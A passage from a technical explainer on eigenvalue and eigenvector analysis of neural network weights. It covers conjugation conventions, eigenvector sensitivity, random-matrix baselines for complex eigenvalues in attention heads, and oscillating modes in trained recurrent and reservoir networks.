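and dividing l by 2 gives the right scale. If the program conjugates l first, the product becomes

1 · 1 + (−i) · (−i) + 0 = 1 − 1 = 0

The product lᴴr is exactly 0 by biorthogonality, because the conjugate of l is the left eigenvector for −i and r is the right eigenvector for i. SciPy's left eigenvector y uses the opposite conjugation convention, so yᵀr is 0 and yᴴr is 2. In NumPy, `vdot` conjugates its first argument and `dot` does not, so `vdot(y, r)` is the correct overlap.

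Skipping the division is more dangerous than dividing by this zero, which at least returns infinities. If a program skips it and uses the conjugate of (1, i, −10i)/2 in the example, its supposed projector sends (x, y, z) to (x, −y + 10z, 0). This matrix has the correct null space and range, but it reflects the vector's component in the mode's plane instead of preserving it. The trace check catches the error because the trace is 0 instead of 2. Tests on matrices with real eigenvalues miss it because real eigenvectors are their own conjugates.

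MATLAB users can make the same mistake by omitting a dot. The recipe in MATLAB's *eig* (2005) computes the eigenvectors of the plain transpose, `A.'`, and transposes the result without conjugating it. Another edition of the MATLAB manual uses the conjugate transpose, `A'`, in both places. With the second recipe, the k-th row for a real matrix belongs to the conjugate of the k-th eigenvalue in the list. That edition also warns that the eigenvalues of A and its transpose may come out in different orders, so users must match them by value. Current versions of MATLAB return left eigenvectors directly, using SciPy's convention.

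Even with the correct conjugate, the projector still has to be scaled. The LAPACK routine gives every eigenvector length 1, according to Arch Linux's *geev(3)* manual page, but this doesn't make the overlap of a left and right eigenvector equal 1. In SciPy's example, a quarter-turn of the plane, the correct overlap of the printed left and right eigenvectors is −1. Without dividing by this overlap, the projector comes out as minus the identity instead of the identity.

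### How far eigenvectors move

Computers round at every step of an eigenvalue computation. Netlib's *Overview*, from the LAPACK users' guide, states that LAPACK's routines therefore return the exact eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a slightly different matrix, A + E, where A is the input and E is near the rounding error. Further training or a coarser number format also changes the weights. How far a mode can be trusted therefore depends on how much it changes when the matrix changes slightly.

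For eigenvalues, the bound is the one already given: a small E moves λ by at most about χ‖E‖, where χ is the eigenvalue condition number. For right eigenvectors, Greenbaum and colleagues give

relative change in r ≤ κ ‖E‖ / gap

to first order, where κ is the condition number of R and the gap is the distance from λ to the nearest other eigenvalue. The same bound holds for left eigenvectors. An eigenvector becomes unreliable when another eigenvalue is close, when the eigenvectors are nearly parallel, or (worst) when both happen together.

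*Error Bounds for the Nonsymmetric Eigenproblem*, a section of the users' guide on Netlib, gives the example of a 3 by 3 matrix of whole numbers with eigenvalues 50, 2 and 1. In single precision, which carries about seven digits, the routine returns 50.00, 1.899 and 1.101. The computed eigenvectors for the last two are off by less than 0.005 degrees, but the true eigenvectors are only 0.04 degrees apart, so each error is about a tenth of the angle between them. The average of the two computed eigenvalues is still correct, at 1.5.

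The two eigenvalues in a complex pair can collide with each other, since the nearest eigenvalue to each may be its own conjugate. Greenbaum and colleagues discuss the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (τ, 0), whose eigenvalues are ±√τ. When τ = −0.0001, the eigenvalues are ±0.01i, and the map makes a quarter-turn and shrinks strongly. When τ = +0.0001, they are ±0.01, and the map no longer has a rotational mode.

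Larger matrices can be far more sensitive. The n by n version has ones just above the diagonal, τ in the bottom left corner and zeros elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are the n-th roots of unity times τ^(1/n). For n = 10 and τ = 0, they are all zero. Changing τ to 10^(-10) spreads them around a circle of radius 0.1, with four complex pairs at ±36, ±72, ±108 and ±144 degrees. These pairs should not be interpreted as four rotations, because they all come from one tiny entry.

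### When two pairs belong together

Two rotational modes can become entangled in the same way. Replace the zeros on the diagonal of the 2 by 2 matrix with quarter-turn blocks, and its other entries with multiples of the identity. The result is

(0, −1, 1, 0)
(1, 0, 0, 1)
(τ, 0, 0, −1)
(0, τ, 1, 0)

with the eigenvalues i ± √τ and their conjugates. Now change τ from −0.0001 to +0.0001, which alters two weights by 0.0002 each.

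| | τ = −0.0001 | τ = +0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalues with positive imaginary part | 1.01i and 0.99i | 0.01 + i and −0.01 + i |
| Turn per step | 90° and 90° | 89.4° and 90.6° |
| Factor per step | 1.01 and 0.99 | 1.00005 for both |
| Angle between the two write planes | 1.1° | 1.1° |

Before the change, one mode grows, the other decays, and both turn at the same speed. Afterwards, the two modes turn at different speeds and neither grows noticeably. The new modes can't be matched to the old ones, because each new eigenvalue is equally far from both old eigenvalues and each new write plane is 0.8 degrees from both old planes. Yet applying either matrix repeatedly gives almost the same result for a while, and the tenth powers of the two matrices differ by only about 0.3%.

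Each eigenvalue has a condition number χ of about 50, the gap is 0.02 and κ is 100. The eigenvector bound is therefore 100 × 0.0002 / 0.02 = 1, which allows a change as large as the vector itself. The eigenvalue bound is 0.01, but the actual shift is 0.014. According to Netlib, such first-order bounds may hold only for extremely small E when a problem is badly conditioned.

The projectors are less reliable than the planes. Each projector maps a unit input along the third axis to a component of length 50. The two components nearly cancel and sum to the original input, so deleting only one mode would change that input by fifty times its length.

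The remedy is to treat the two pairs as one four-dimensional subspace. Greenbaum and colleagues cite a large literature on the average of a cluster of eigenvalues and on the cluster's invariant subspace, neither of which requires separating the eigenvalues within the cluster. In the example, the average of the two eigenvalues with positive imaginary part is i before and after the change. If the matrix were part of a larger one whose other eigenvalues were well separated from these, the four-dimensional subspace and its projector would also stay nearly fixed.

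To compute that projector, find four orthonormal vectors that span the two write planes together and put them in the columns of a matrix R₄. Do the same for the two read planes to get L₄. Then

P₄ = R₄ (L₄ᵀ R₄)⁻¹ L₄ᵀ

which needs no individual eigenvector. The real Schur form, described below, supplies both sets of columns: put the two pairs first in the Schur form of A for R₄, and first in that of Aᵀ for L₄.

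Netlib also gives a rule that can be used to decide when to merge. Each computed eigenvalue is the center of a disc of radius nχ‖E‖, where n is the number of rows. If a group of discs overlap each other but no others, the bound guarantees only the number of true eigenvalues in their union. In the example, the radius is 4 × 50 × 0.0002 = 0.04 and the eigenvalues are 0.02 apart, so the discs overlap. For large matrices, the factor n makes the rule very conservative, and it is more useful to perturb the weights and recompute. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 rounds each weight by up to 0.4%, and models usually behave much the same after such rounding, so a mode that doesn't survive it is unlikely to matter on its own.

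Even for well-separated modes, comparisons between training checkpoints should use eigenvalues and projectors, which do not depend on the scale and phase of the eigenvectors. Greenbaum and colleagues compare several ways of fixing that scale and phase and find that none works in every case.

### Alternatives to eigenvectors

Several other decompositions avoid unstable eigenvectors, but each has a drawback. The 3 by 3 matrix from the start of the section shows how much their results can differ.

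| Method | Result for the 3 by 3 matrix |
|---|---|
| Matched eigenvectors | quarter-turn with factor 1; read and write planes tilted by 84° |
| Real Schur form, rotation first | circular quarter-turn in the write plane; coupling of 10 |
| Real Schur form, rotation last | elongated quarter-turn in the read plane; coupling of 0.995 |
| Singular values | gains of 10.05, 1 and 0 |
| Antisymmetric part | quarter-turn with factor 5.1 in a third plane |

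**The real Schur form** is A = Q T Qᵀ. The columns of Q are orthonormal, and T has zeros below its diagonal blocks, which are single numbers for real eigenvalues and 2 by 2 blocks for conjugate pairs. Eigenvalue routines compute this form as an intermediate step. *F08NBF (DGEEVX)*, the manual entry for one such routine, describes reducing A to this form with orthogonal transformations, reading the conjugate pairs from the 2 by 2 blocks, and then computing the eigenvectors. Because Q is orthogonal, changing to its coordinates does not magnify errors. NumPy's documentation recommends the Schur routine for normal matrices because, unlike the eigenvector routine, it guarantees orthogonal vectors.

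The entries of T above the blocks are one-way couplings, through which a later block affects an earlier one. Kerg and colleagues call them feed-forward connections, and use a mirror-image form with the couplings below the diagonal. Even when every block is zero, and therefore every eigenvalue is too, a signal can pass along the chain of couplings and grow for up to as many steps as the matrix has rows. The Schur form shows the couplings that cause this growth, which a list of modes leaves out.

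The Schur form's weakness is that its blocks are not independent modes. Only the first block's columns of Q span its write plane, because the later columns are made perpendicular to the earlier ones. The last block's columns span its read plane. Reordering the blocks therefore changes both their entries and the coupling between them. The 3 by 3 matrix is already in Schur form with its rotation first, and the coupling is 10. With the zero eigenvalue first, the rotation's block has off-diagonal entries of −10.05 and 0.0995, and the coupling falls to 0.995. Most of the non-normality then appears in the shape of the orbit rather than in the coupling.

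A study that reports coupling strengths has to state the order of its Schur blocks. In *Task-Restricted Symmetries in Recurrent Weight Space*, Dräger (2026) uses Schur coordinates because ill-conditioned eigenvectors make comparisons between training runs unstable, and sorts the blocks by decreasing modulus. Sorting by modulus works less well when two moduli are nearly equal, since a small weight change can swap their order. Dräger, like Fernando and Guitchounts, deletes or rescales the couplings of trained networks while holding the eigenvalues fixed.

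**The singular value decomposition** writes A as a sum of terms σ a bᵀ, with orthonormal input directions b and orthonormal output directions a. A unit input along b produces an output of length σ along a. This is often the most relevant information for a matrix that a network applies once. The singular values are also stable, since adding E to A changes each by at most ‖E‖.

In the example, the largest gain is 10.05, for an input along (0, −1, 10), which the map sends to the first axis. This gain does not show that the output will then circle forever at the same size. Fernando and Guitchounts raise this objection to earlier studies of transformers, because singular values reduce each mode to a non-negative scale factor and discard its phase. A rotation by 40 degrees, a rotation by 140 degrees and the identity all have singular values of 1.

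The singular vectors and singular values together determine A, so they contain the missing information, but not as one angle per mode. The singular vectors are also least well defined for the cleanest rotations. A circular mode of a normal matrix has two equal singular values, so any two perpendicular directions in its plane can serve as input vectors, and a little noise determines which ones the program returns.

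A matrix A is the sum of its symmetric part, S = (A + Aᵀ)/2, and its antisymmetric part, K = (A − Aᵀ)/2. The size of K is not a reliable test for rotation in A, even though a non-zero K has imaginary eigenvalues and rotates vectors by itself. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 10) and (0, 2) has real eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but its antisymmetric part has entries of 5 and −5 and eigenvalues ±5i. The symmetric part stretches one direction and flips another strongly enough to stop any vector from going all the way round.

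A 2 by 2 matrix has complex eigenvalues when twice the absolute value of K's off-diagonal entry exceeds the difference between the two eigenvalues of S, which is equivalent to the discriminant test given earlier. Here those values are 10 and 10.05, so the eigenvalues are real, but replacing the zero in the corner with −0.03 makes them complex.

What does hold is the implication in the other direction. Let v be a unit eigenvector of A with eigenvalue a + ib. Then

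a + ib = vᴴ A v = vᴴ S v + vᴴ K v

The first term on the right is always real and the second is always imaginary, so ib = vᴴ K v, and |b| is at most ‖K‖. A complex pair therefore requires a non-zero antisymmetric part, and a small antisymmetric part allows only small imaginary parts. A normal matrix with a non-zero antisymmetric part always has a complex pair, because a normal matrix with only real eigenvalues is symmetric.

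A must have at least one complex pair if the sum of the squared entries of K is larger than the sum of the squared entries of S. The squares of A's eigenvalues add up to the sum for S minus the sum for K, so their total is then negative, which is impossible if all the eigenvalues are real. However, K does not give the pair's angle or plane. In the 3 by 3 example, the sums are 50 for S and 52 for K, so A has a complex pair. But the plane that K rotates is tilted 79 degrees from the mode's write plane and 6 degrees from its read plane, and K's factor is 5.1, while the mode's is 1.

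## How many complex eigenvalues does chance alone produce?

If the entries of an n by n matrix are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, nearly all of its eigenvalues will be complex when n is large. Such matrices form the real Ginibre ensemble, which Jean Ginibre introduced in 1965. They are untrained, so a property they share with a network's weights is not by itself evidence that the network learned it.

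Edelman, Kostlan and Shub (1993), in *How Many Eigenvalues of a Random Matrix are Real?*, proved that the average number of real eigenvalues approaches √(2n/π), or about 0.8√n. Their more exact series begins

√(2n/π) (1 − 3/(8n)) + ½

so the simple formula is about half an eigenvalue too low.

| Size n | √(2n/π) | Average number of real eigenvalues | Complex share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 29% |
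| 10 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 71% |
| 64 | 6.4 | 6.8 | 89% |
| 128 | 9.0 | 9.5 | 93% |
| 2,560 | 40.4 | 40.9 | 98.4% |
| 4,096 | 51.1 | 51.6 | 98.7% |

The first sizes after the toy cases are typical of attention heads, and the last two are residual stream widths. At those widths, a layer's Jacobian with 98% complex eigenvalues would have about as many as chance alone produces.

The square root arises because the real eigenvalues lie along a line while the complex ones cover an area. With entries of variance 1, the eigenvalues fill a disc of radius √n almost evenly. The real ones lie along its diameter, which has length 2√n, with an average of 1/√(2π) per unit of length, so there are about √(2n/π) of them.

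The number of real eigenvalues in an individual matrix stays fairly close to the average. For large n, its variance is 2 − √2, or 0.59, times its mean. In *The Product of m real N × N Ginibre matrices*, Akemann and Byun (2022) credit this result to Forrester and Nagao. The standard deviation is then about 2 for n = 64 and 5.5 for n = 4,096, so a 64 by 64 matrix with four or eight real eigenvalues is unremarkable. Edelman and colleagues put the probability that all n eigenvalues are real at 2^(−n(n−1)/4), which is 2^(−1008) for n = 64.

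The entries need not be normally distributed, which matters because many networks start from uniformly distributed weights. Edelman and colleagues also tried entries uniform between −1 and 1, and entries equal to −1 or 1 at random. At n = 900, these matrices had on average 24.6 and 24.7 real eigenvalues, respectively, against 24.4 in theory for normal entries. Young (2026) has since proved the √(2n/π) law for the ±1 case in *The Number of Real Eigenvalues of a Random Sign Matrix*.

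### Products of random matrices

At the start of training, an attention head's OV matrix is a product of two independent random matrices, which tends to have more real eigenvalues than a single random matrix. Simm (2017), in *On the real spectrum of a product of Gaussian random matrices*, proved that a product of m independent n by n Gaussian matrices has about √(2nm/π) real eigenvalues. For n = 64, that is about 6.4 for a single matrix and 9.0 for a product of two.

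In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, a head's factors are rectangular. W_V has 64 rows and 768 columns, and W_O has the opposite shape. The non-zero eigenvalues of W_O W_V are those of the 64 by 64 matrix W_V W_O, as before. *Real Eigenvalues of Asymmetric Wishart Matrices* (Byun and Noda, 2025) derives a formula for the expected number of real eigenvalues of such products, which gives 6.5 for GPT-2's dimensions. This is close to the single-matrix value because each entry of W_V W_O is a sum of 768 independent products and so is nearly normal. About 57 of a newly initialized head's 64 non-zero eigenvalues are therefore expected to be complex. The same holds for the QK matrix, which is also a product of two thin factors.

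Byun and Noda also allow the corresponding entries of the two factors to be correlated, which makes the product more symmetric. For GPT-2's dimensions, a correlation of 0.5 raises the expected number of real eigenvalues from 6.5 to 8.3. With a correlation of 1, the product is symmetric and all 64 eigenvalues are real.

Real eigenvalues are more common in products of many independent Gaussian matrices than in a single one. Akemann and Byun show that when the number of factors equals the size of the matrices, about 58% of the eigenvalues are real in the limit of large size. At a fixed size, the probability that all of them are real tends to 1 as the number of factors grows. Products of the Jacobians of many layers should show some of this effect, though those Jacobians are neither independent nor Gaussian. Powers of a single matrix A generally don't, because a complex eigenvalue λ with angle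 θ becomes λ^k in A^k, which is still complex unless kθ is a multiple of 180 degrees.

### Adding the identity

A transformer layer's Jacobian is I + J, where J is the Jacobian of the layer's own computation. The identity adds 1 to every eigenvalue of J but leaves the imaginary parts unchanged, so I + J has as many real eigenvalues as J.

Adding the identity to J changes the angles of its eigenvalues. If the eigenvalues of J fill a disc of radius 0.5 around zero, those of I + J fill a disc of the same radius around 1, and none has an angle larger than 30 degrees. Small angles in a layer's Jacobian are therefore partly due to the architecture.

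This argument holds only when all the added diagonal entries are equal. *Generic real Jordan canonical forms* (2026) tested unequal entries by adding the diagonal 2, 4, 6, up to 30 to a million random 15 by 15 matrices. Every possible number of real eigenvalues occurred, from 1 to 15. A diagonal matrix with well-separated entries has only real eigenvalues, and the random part often does not bring two of them together to form a conjugate pair.

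### Angles found by searching

The disc of eigenvalues has no preferred direction, so the angles of the complex pairs are spread almost evenly between 0 and 180 degrees, except in a thin strip along the real axis, where Würfel and colleagues describe a shortage of complex eigenvalues. A random 64 by 64 matrix has about 29 complex pairs, or about one for every six degrees.

Suppose a researcher searches the OV matrices of GPT-2 small for a rotation by 51.4 degrees, the angle of the weekday shift. At the start of training, the model's 144 heads have about 4,100 complex pairs in total. About four or five of these would fall within a tenth of a degree of the target by chance alone. A close match is therefore evidence only if the researcher chose the head in advance or allowed for the size of the search. An eigenvalue far outside the disc is more interesting, because large random matrices of this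 kind almost never have one.

### Mismatched eigenvectors

Random matrices also have badly mismatched left and right eigenvectors, as their large condition numbers, mentioned earlier, show. Chalker and Mehlig (1998), in *Eigenvector statistics in non-Hermitian random matrix ensembles*, calculated the average squared condition number for large matrices with complex Gaussian entries:

average χ² ≈ n (1 − ρ²)

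Here ρ is the eigenvalue's distance from the centre of the disc, as a fraction of the radius. The growth with n is the same as if l and r were independent random vectors, because two random unit vectors in n dimensions typically have an overlap of about 1/√n, and χ is 1 divided by the overlap. The same average holds for most complex pairs of real Gaussian matrices.

The average of χ² does not show its long tail. In the distribution that Würfel and colleagues quote for complex matrices, half of the eigenvalues near the centre of the disc have χ² below 0.6n, but about one in 200 has χ² above 10n. Their simulations suggest that complex pairs of real matrices follow the same distribution away from the real axis. For real eigenvalues of real matrices, the tail is so heavy that the average is infinite. Medians are therefore safer to compare than means, and a single very large condition number can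 arise by chance.

For an attention head, the dimension that matters is the width of the stream. A head's eigenvectors are r = W_O s and l = W_Vᵀ t / λ, where s and t are the eigenvectors of the small matrix. If W_O and W_V are random and much longer than they are wide, each stretches all the vectors it receives by roughly the same factor. Combining these factors with the formula above gives, for a stream of d dimensions,

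χ² ≈ d (1 − ρ²) / ρ²

In an untrained GPT-2 head, an eigenvalue pair at 0.7 of the radius would have χ² near 800, or χ near 28, and its read and write planes would be within a few degrees of perpendicular. In a trained head, a small angle between the planes would therefore be more noteworthy than a large one.

The mismatch affects how signals fade. Chalker and Mehlig studied the continuous-time linear system du/dt = (J − I) u, where J is random and its eigenvalue disc is scaled to radius 1. The average squared length of a signal falls as 1/√(4πt). With the same eigenvalues but orthogonal eigenvectors, it would fall as 1/√(4πt³), making it a hundred times smaller at t = 100. A network that holds a signal for longer than expected from its eigenvalues may therefore do so by chance.

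These results extend beyond Gaussian matrices. *Universality for Diagonal Eigenvector Overlaps of non-Hermitian Random Matrices* (2024) proves that the statistics of χ² are universal for complex matrices and for the real eigenvalues of real ones. *Optimal Lower Bound on Eigenvector Overlaps for non-Hermitian Random Matrices* (2023) gives a lower bound on the overlaps for the sum of an arbitrary fixed matrix and a random one, which more closely models trained weights with leftover noise. Symmetry constraints can alter the formulas, and *Universal Eigenvector Statistics of Non-Hermitian Random Matrices* (2026) derives them for ten symmetry classes.

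### What to keep fixed

There are many kinds of random matrix, and *How many zeros of a random polynomial are real?* warns against equating a random matrix with a "typical" one. A baseline should share the trained matrix's incidental properties and differ in the property under study.

Rank is the most obvious of these. A newly initialized OV matrix in GPT-2 is 768 by 768 but has rank 64, so 704 of its eigenvalues are zero and only about 57, or 7%, are complex. In a full-rank Gaussian matrix of the same size, 97% are complex. This difference comes entirely from the shape of the head, but could be mistaken for a lack of rotation.

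Singular values matter too, as a 2 by 2 matrix shows. Fix its singular values, σ₁ and σ₂, and choose its input and output directions at random. Half of the choices include a reflection, which makes the determinant negative and both eigenvalues real. The others amount, after a change of axes, to a stretch followed by a rotation through a random angle φ. The trace is then (σ₁ + σ₂) cos φ and the determinant is σ₁σ₂, so the eigenvalues are complex exactly when

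|cos φ| < 2√(σ₁σ₂) / (σ₁ + σ₂)

| σ₁ : σ₂ | Chance of a complex pair |
|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 50% |
| 4 : 1 | 30% |
| 100 : 1 | 6% |

Complex pairs become rarer as the singular values become more unequal, and the share of complex eigenvalues varies over a wider range in large matrices. If all the singular values are equal, the matrix is a multiple of an orthogonal one, so its real eigenvalues can take only two values. For even n, a random choice of directions then gives at most two real eigenvalues. If each singular value is vastly larger than the next, the eigenvalues usually have very different moduli. Members of a conjugate pair have the same modulus, so almost all the eigenvalues must then be real. Long products of matrices lose their complex pairs for the same reason. Training that only made a head's singular values more unequal would reduce its share of complex eigenvalues without aligning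 any directions.

The best baseline depends on the question:

| Baseline | What it keeps | What a difference can reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian matrix | size | rank, singular values or directions |
| Product of Gaussian factors | size and rank | singular values or directions |
| Same singular values, random directions | size, rank and singular values | how input and output directions line up |
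| The network before training | architecture and initial weights | any effect of training |

Of the four baselines, only an untrained network shows the full effect of training, but it doesn't separate changes in singular values from changes in direction. It also works for Jacobians, which depend on the inputs and the nonlinear functions as well as the weights. A fair comparison needs several random initializations, because a single one doesn't show how much the results vary by chance.

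### A matched baseline for attention heads

In *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint*, Li (2026) applied the third kind of baseline to QK matrices. The singular value decomposition of a head's QK matrix is M = U Σ Vᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values and the columns of U and V are orthonormal output and input directions. The baseline keeps Σ and replaces U and V with random orthonormal sets. The resulting matrix has the same non-zero eigenvalues as Σ Vᵀ U, which is only 64 by 64 in GPT-2, so many random draws take little compute. For each head, the draws give a mean and a spread to compare with the real matrix.

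Li compares two measures. The antisymmetric share is ‖K‖ / ‖M‖, where K is the antisymmetric part of M and the bars here denote the square root of the sum of squared entries. Its baseline value in GPT-2 is 0.707, or 1/√2. To see why, write

‖K‖² = (‖M‖² − Σ λ²) / 2

where the sum on the right runs over the squared eigenvalues. With random directions, this sum is close to zero on average, so K accounts for half of ‖M‖². The value is nearly the same for any set of singular values, provided that no few of them dominate. A head with an antisymmetric share of 0.6 is thus more symmetric than chance, even though 0.6 may sound high.

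The imaginary share of the spectrum is the sum of |Im λ| over all eigenvalues divided by the sum of |λ|. Its baseline value in GPT-2 is 0.608. If the eigenvalues pointed evenly in all directions, the share would be the average of |sin θ|, which is 2/π, or about 0.637. Real eigenvalues lower the share because they add only to the denominator. The shortage of complex eigenvalues near the real axis partly offsets this, because the missing ones would have had small imaginary parts. The number of real eigenvalues depends on the singular values, so the baseline is not 0.608 in every model.

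Measurements of untrained networks support the construction of the matched baseline. Li found a median imaginary share of 0.61 in two Pythia models before the first training step. In trained GPT-2, 141 of the 144 heads differ from this baseline by more than two standard deviations on at least one of the two measures.

Such a difference shows that a head's input and output directions are not randomly oriented relative to each other, but it does not show why. W_Q and W_K read from the same residual stream, so both may align with the directions in which its vectors vary most, and this alone would make M more symmetric than the baseline. The baseline also keeps the trained singular values, so comparing M with it cannot reveal a change in rotation that comes from those values.

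## How are oscillating modes found in trained recurrent networks?

Training a network to produce a sine wave allows a stricter test for oscillating modes than counting complex eigenvalue pairs. The experimenter knows the frequency in advance, so a mode that rotates at that frequency is unlikely to be a coincidence. It is difficult to choose the state at which to compute the recurrent network's Jacobian, because the Jacobian depends on the state, which changes at every step.

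### Fixed points and slow points

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, proposed computing the Jacobian at states where the network is at rest or nearly so. Their networks run in continuous time, dx/dt = F(x), so F(x) is the velocity of the state x. An optimisation routine searches for states that minimise

q(x) = ½ |F(x)|²

which is zero exactly at the fixed points. For a network that updates in steps, F is the change from one step to the next.

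Minimising q can find stable fixed points, fixed points that repel in every direction, and saddles, which attract along most directions and repel along a few. Running the network until it settles would find only the stable points, and running it backwards would find only those that repel in every direction. The routine starts many times, usually from states the network passes through while doing its task.

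Sometimes the search stops at a state where q is small but not zero, which Sussillo and Barak call a slow point. The gradient of q is JᵀF, where J is the Jacobian of F. This gradient is zero at a slow point, so the velocity F is a left eigenvector of J with eigenvalue 0. The linear description is useful there for displacements δ large enough that Jδ outweighs the remaining velocity, but small enough that Jδ also outweighs the second-order terms.

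A network may not use every fixed point that a search finds. Sussillo and Barak ran 600 searches on a 1,000-unit network that stores three bits and found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each possible memory, and 16 were saddles with a single unstable direction. When they varied the strength of the input pulse that flips a bit, intermediate pulses brought the state increasingly close to a saddle between the two memories, which is good evidence that the saddle takes part in the switch. The remaining two fixed points had four unstable directions each and no obvious use.

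Their sine-wave generator had 200 units and a constant input that selected one of 51 frequencies. Because this input is part of F, each frequency had its own fixed point, which lay in the middle of the corresponding orbit. Each fixed point had exactly two unstable directions, corresponding to one conjugate pair of eigenvalues, and the pair's imaginary part closely matched the target frequency. This match was not guaranteed, because the state stays far from the fixed point while the network oscillates.

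### From an eigenvalue to a frequency

In continuous time, a mode with eigenvalue a + ib grows at rate a, so it is unstable if a is positive. It turns by b radians, or b/2π cycles, per unit of time. In a network that updates in steps, a mode is unstable if the modulus of its eigenvalue exceeds 1, and its frequency is θ/360 cycles per step, where θ is the eigenvalue's angle in degrees.

The eigenvalue 0.992 + 0.189i has a modulus of 1.01 and an angle of 10.8 degrees, so its frequency is 10.8/360 = 0.03 cycles per step, or one cycle in about 33 steps. If each step lasts 10 milliseconds, that is 3 cycles per second. Because the modulus is 1.01, the oscillation grows by 1% per step, which compounds to 39% per cycle and more than a hundredfold over 500 steps.

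### The same mode in thousands of networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues tested whether this mechanism depends on the network's architecture. They trained the vanilla network, which uses the simple update given earlier, and three gated networks, the UGRNN, GRU and LSTM. A gate is a factor between 0 and 1, computed from the state and the input, that controls how much of its old value a unit keeps. They trained each architecture with two activation functions, three sizes and four strengths of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), which makes 96 configurations. With 30 random seeds for each, they trained 2,880 networks per task.

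In the sine-wave task, the network had to produce a sine wave for 500 steps at a frequency set by a constant input, between 0.01 and 0.05 cycles per step. LSTMs with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative inputs with zero, did not train well, and the analysis excludes them. The other networks had a single fixed point for each target frequency, with one slightly unstable complex eigenvalue pair. The pair's angle followed the target frequency, with small errors that differed systematically between architectures.

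An eigenvalue pair whose angle tracks the frequency across a fivefold range, in networks of different sizes and designs, is much stronger evidence than a single matching angle. The evidence is still correlational, because the experimenters did not remove the pair from a trained network to see whether the oscillation stopped.

Common measures of similarity between activity patterns grouped the same networks mainly by architecture and activation function. In one comparison on an integration task, trained ReLU networks resembled untrained ReLU networks more than they resembled trained tanh networks. Fixed points and their eigenvalues were much more similar across designs.

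### Reservoirs trained on periodic data

In a reservoir network, the recurrent weights stay random and training sets only the output weights. The output then feeds back into the network. Hakim and Karma (2026), in *Theory of temporal pattern learning in echo state networks*, study the version

dx/dt = −x + gM φ(x) + c z, with z = wᵀ φ(x)

Here M is a random matrix whose eigenvalues fill a disc of radius 1, g scales it, c is a fixed feedback vector, w holds the trained output weights and φ is tanh. Near x = 0, where tanh is almost linear, the Jacobian is

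L = −I + gM + c wᵀ

so training adds a matrix of rank one to a random matrix.

If φ is exactly linear, the new modes fall exactly on the frequencies in the training data. During training, the target signal takes the place of z. A component of the signal with frequency ω drives the network into a pattern r that oscillates at the same frequency and satisfies iω r = (−I + gM) r + c. Training chooses w so that the output reproduces the signal, which means wᵀr = 1. When the output then replaces the signal,

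L r = (−I + gM) r + c (wᵀr) = iω r

and r is a right eigenvector of L with eigenvalue iω. Hakim and Karma trained a 500-unit linear network on a rough sawtooth wave made of three sine waves, with frequencies ω, 3ω and 5ω. The trained Jacobian had three pairs with exactly these imaginary parts and no real part. Random matrix theory would not predict these pairs, because for g = 0.9 the random part's eigenvalues all have real parts of about −0.1 or lower.

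Kaplan, Padoan and Bizyaeva (2026), in *On Dominant Manifolds in Reservoir Computing Networks*, prove a more general result for linear reservoirs, which requires neither periodic data nor random weights. With unlimited training data, and provided that the untrained network damps all other directions, the number of eigenvalues with zero real part equals the dimension of the subspace that the data excite in the network. The proof uses the matrix C, the average of x xᵀ over the states during training, which satisfies

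L C + C Lᵀ = 0

In coordinates where C is the identity on the excited subspace, this equation implies that L is antisymmetric there, so its eigenvalues there are imaginary or zero.

In one simulation, the training data came from an oscillator with five variables. As the amount of data grew, five of the network's 100 eigenvalues left their common starting point and approached the imaginary axis. Duplicating an input channel did not cause a sixth to do so. In a linear reservoir, then, these modes reflect what the training data contained, but they do little to distinguish the network from others that learned the same signal.

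### What limits the amplitude

An oscillation in a linear reservoir can have any amplitude, so any disturbance changes its size permanently. A tanh nonlinearity can make the oscillation settle at one amplitude, because tanh leaves small inputs almost unchanged (0.1 becomes 0.0997) but compresses large ones (1 becomes 0.76). A slightly unstable mode therefore grows while it is small, and the compression increases with its amplitude until it cancels the growth.

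Hakim and Karma turn this into a formula. Write the output as A e^(iωt) plus its conjugate, so that its peak is 2|A|. For weak signals, A changes slowly according to

dA/dt = (λ − iω) A + γ |A|² A

where λ is the mode's eigenvalue at x = 0 and γ measures the effect of the compression. With r scaled so that wᵀr = 1, and l so that lᵀr = 1, the coefficient is

γ = −(λ + 1) Σ lⱼ |rⱼ|² rⱼ

where the sum runs over the units. It needs a matched pair of left and right eigenvectors, because the compression acts on the pattern r and only the part of the result that l reads feeds back into the mode. The amplitude stops changing when

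|A|² = −Re λ / Re γ

and the frequency is then Im λ + |A|² Im γ.

For a cosine with a peak of 0.1 and a period of 20 time units, the real part of γ is about −5.2 in very large networks. Since |A| is 0.05, the real part of λ must be 5.2 × 0.05² = 0.013. In a linear model of the network, the oscillation would grow by about 30% per cycle.

The compression also slows the oscillation. In the limit of large networks and weak signals, the imaginary part of γ is ω times its real part, which here gives a slowdown of about 1.3%. The frequency set by the eigenvalue must therefore be about 1.3% higher than the target for the output to match it. Maheswaranathan and colleagues likewise attribute the small frequency errors in their networks to higher-order terms.

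The oscillation is robust because the fixed point is unstable. If λ has a positive real part and γ has a negative real part, the network returns to the right amplitude after a small disturbance. If both signs are reversed, the formula gives the same amplitude, but any disturbance grows. Many trained networks of 10 units had this defect, but almost none with 100 or more units did.

The eigenvalues at the fixed point can still be a poor guide to what the network does. When Hakim and Karma raised g to 1.1, a trained network had seven unstable eigenvalues besides the pair for the target cosine, but the network produced a clean cosine because the large oscillation compressed the units enough to damp the other unstable modes. Training failed when the target was too weak to damp them.

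The opposite problem occurred with the three-frequency sawtooth in tanh networks. At a period of 20, only 12 of 100 trained networks kept producing the wave after a small disturbance, compared with 97 of 100 at a period of 40. Whether the wave persisted depended on the growth rate of the network's fastest mode, corrected for the influence of its slowest mode. The sign of this corrected rate correctly predicted the outcome for 399 of 400 networks.

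*Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) models behaviour further from a fixed point by replacing the flat planes of the linear analysis with curved surfaces. Each surface is tangent to the eigenvectors at the fixed point, attracts nearby states and has its own small nonlinear model of the dynamics.

### Modes that hold a value

Maheswaranathan and colleagues also trained their networks to integrate. Each network received two streams of random numbers over 30 steps, along with a constant cue indicating which stream to add up, and had to output the running total of that stream. The fixed points lay approximately along a line, and each position on the line corresponded to a different total.

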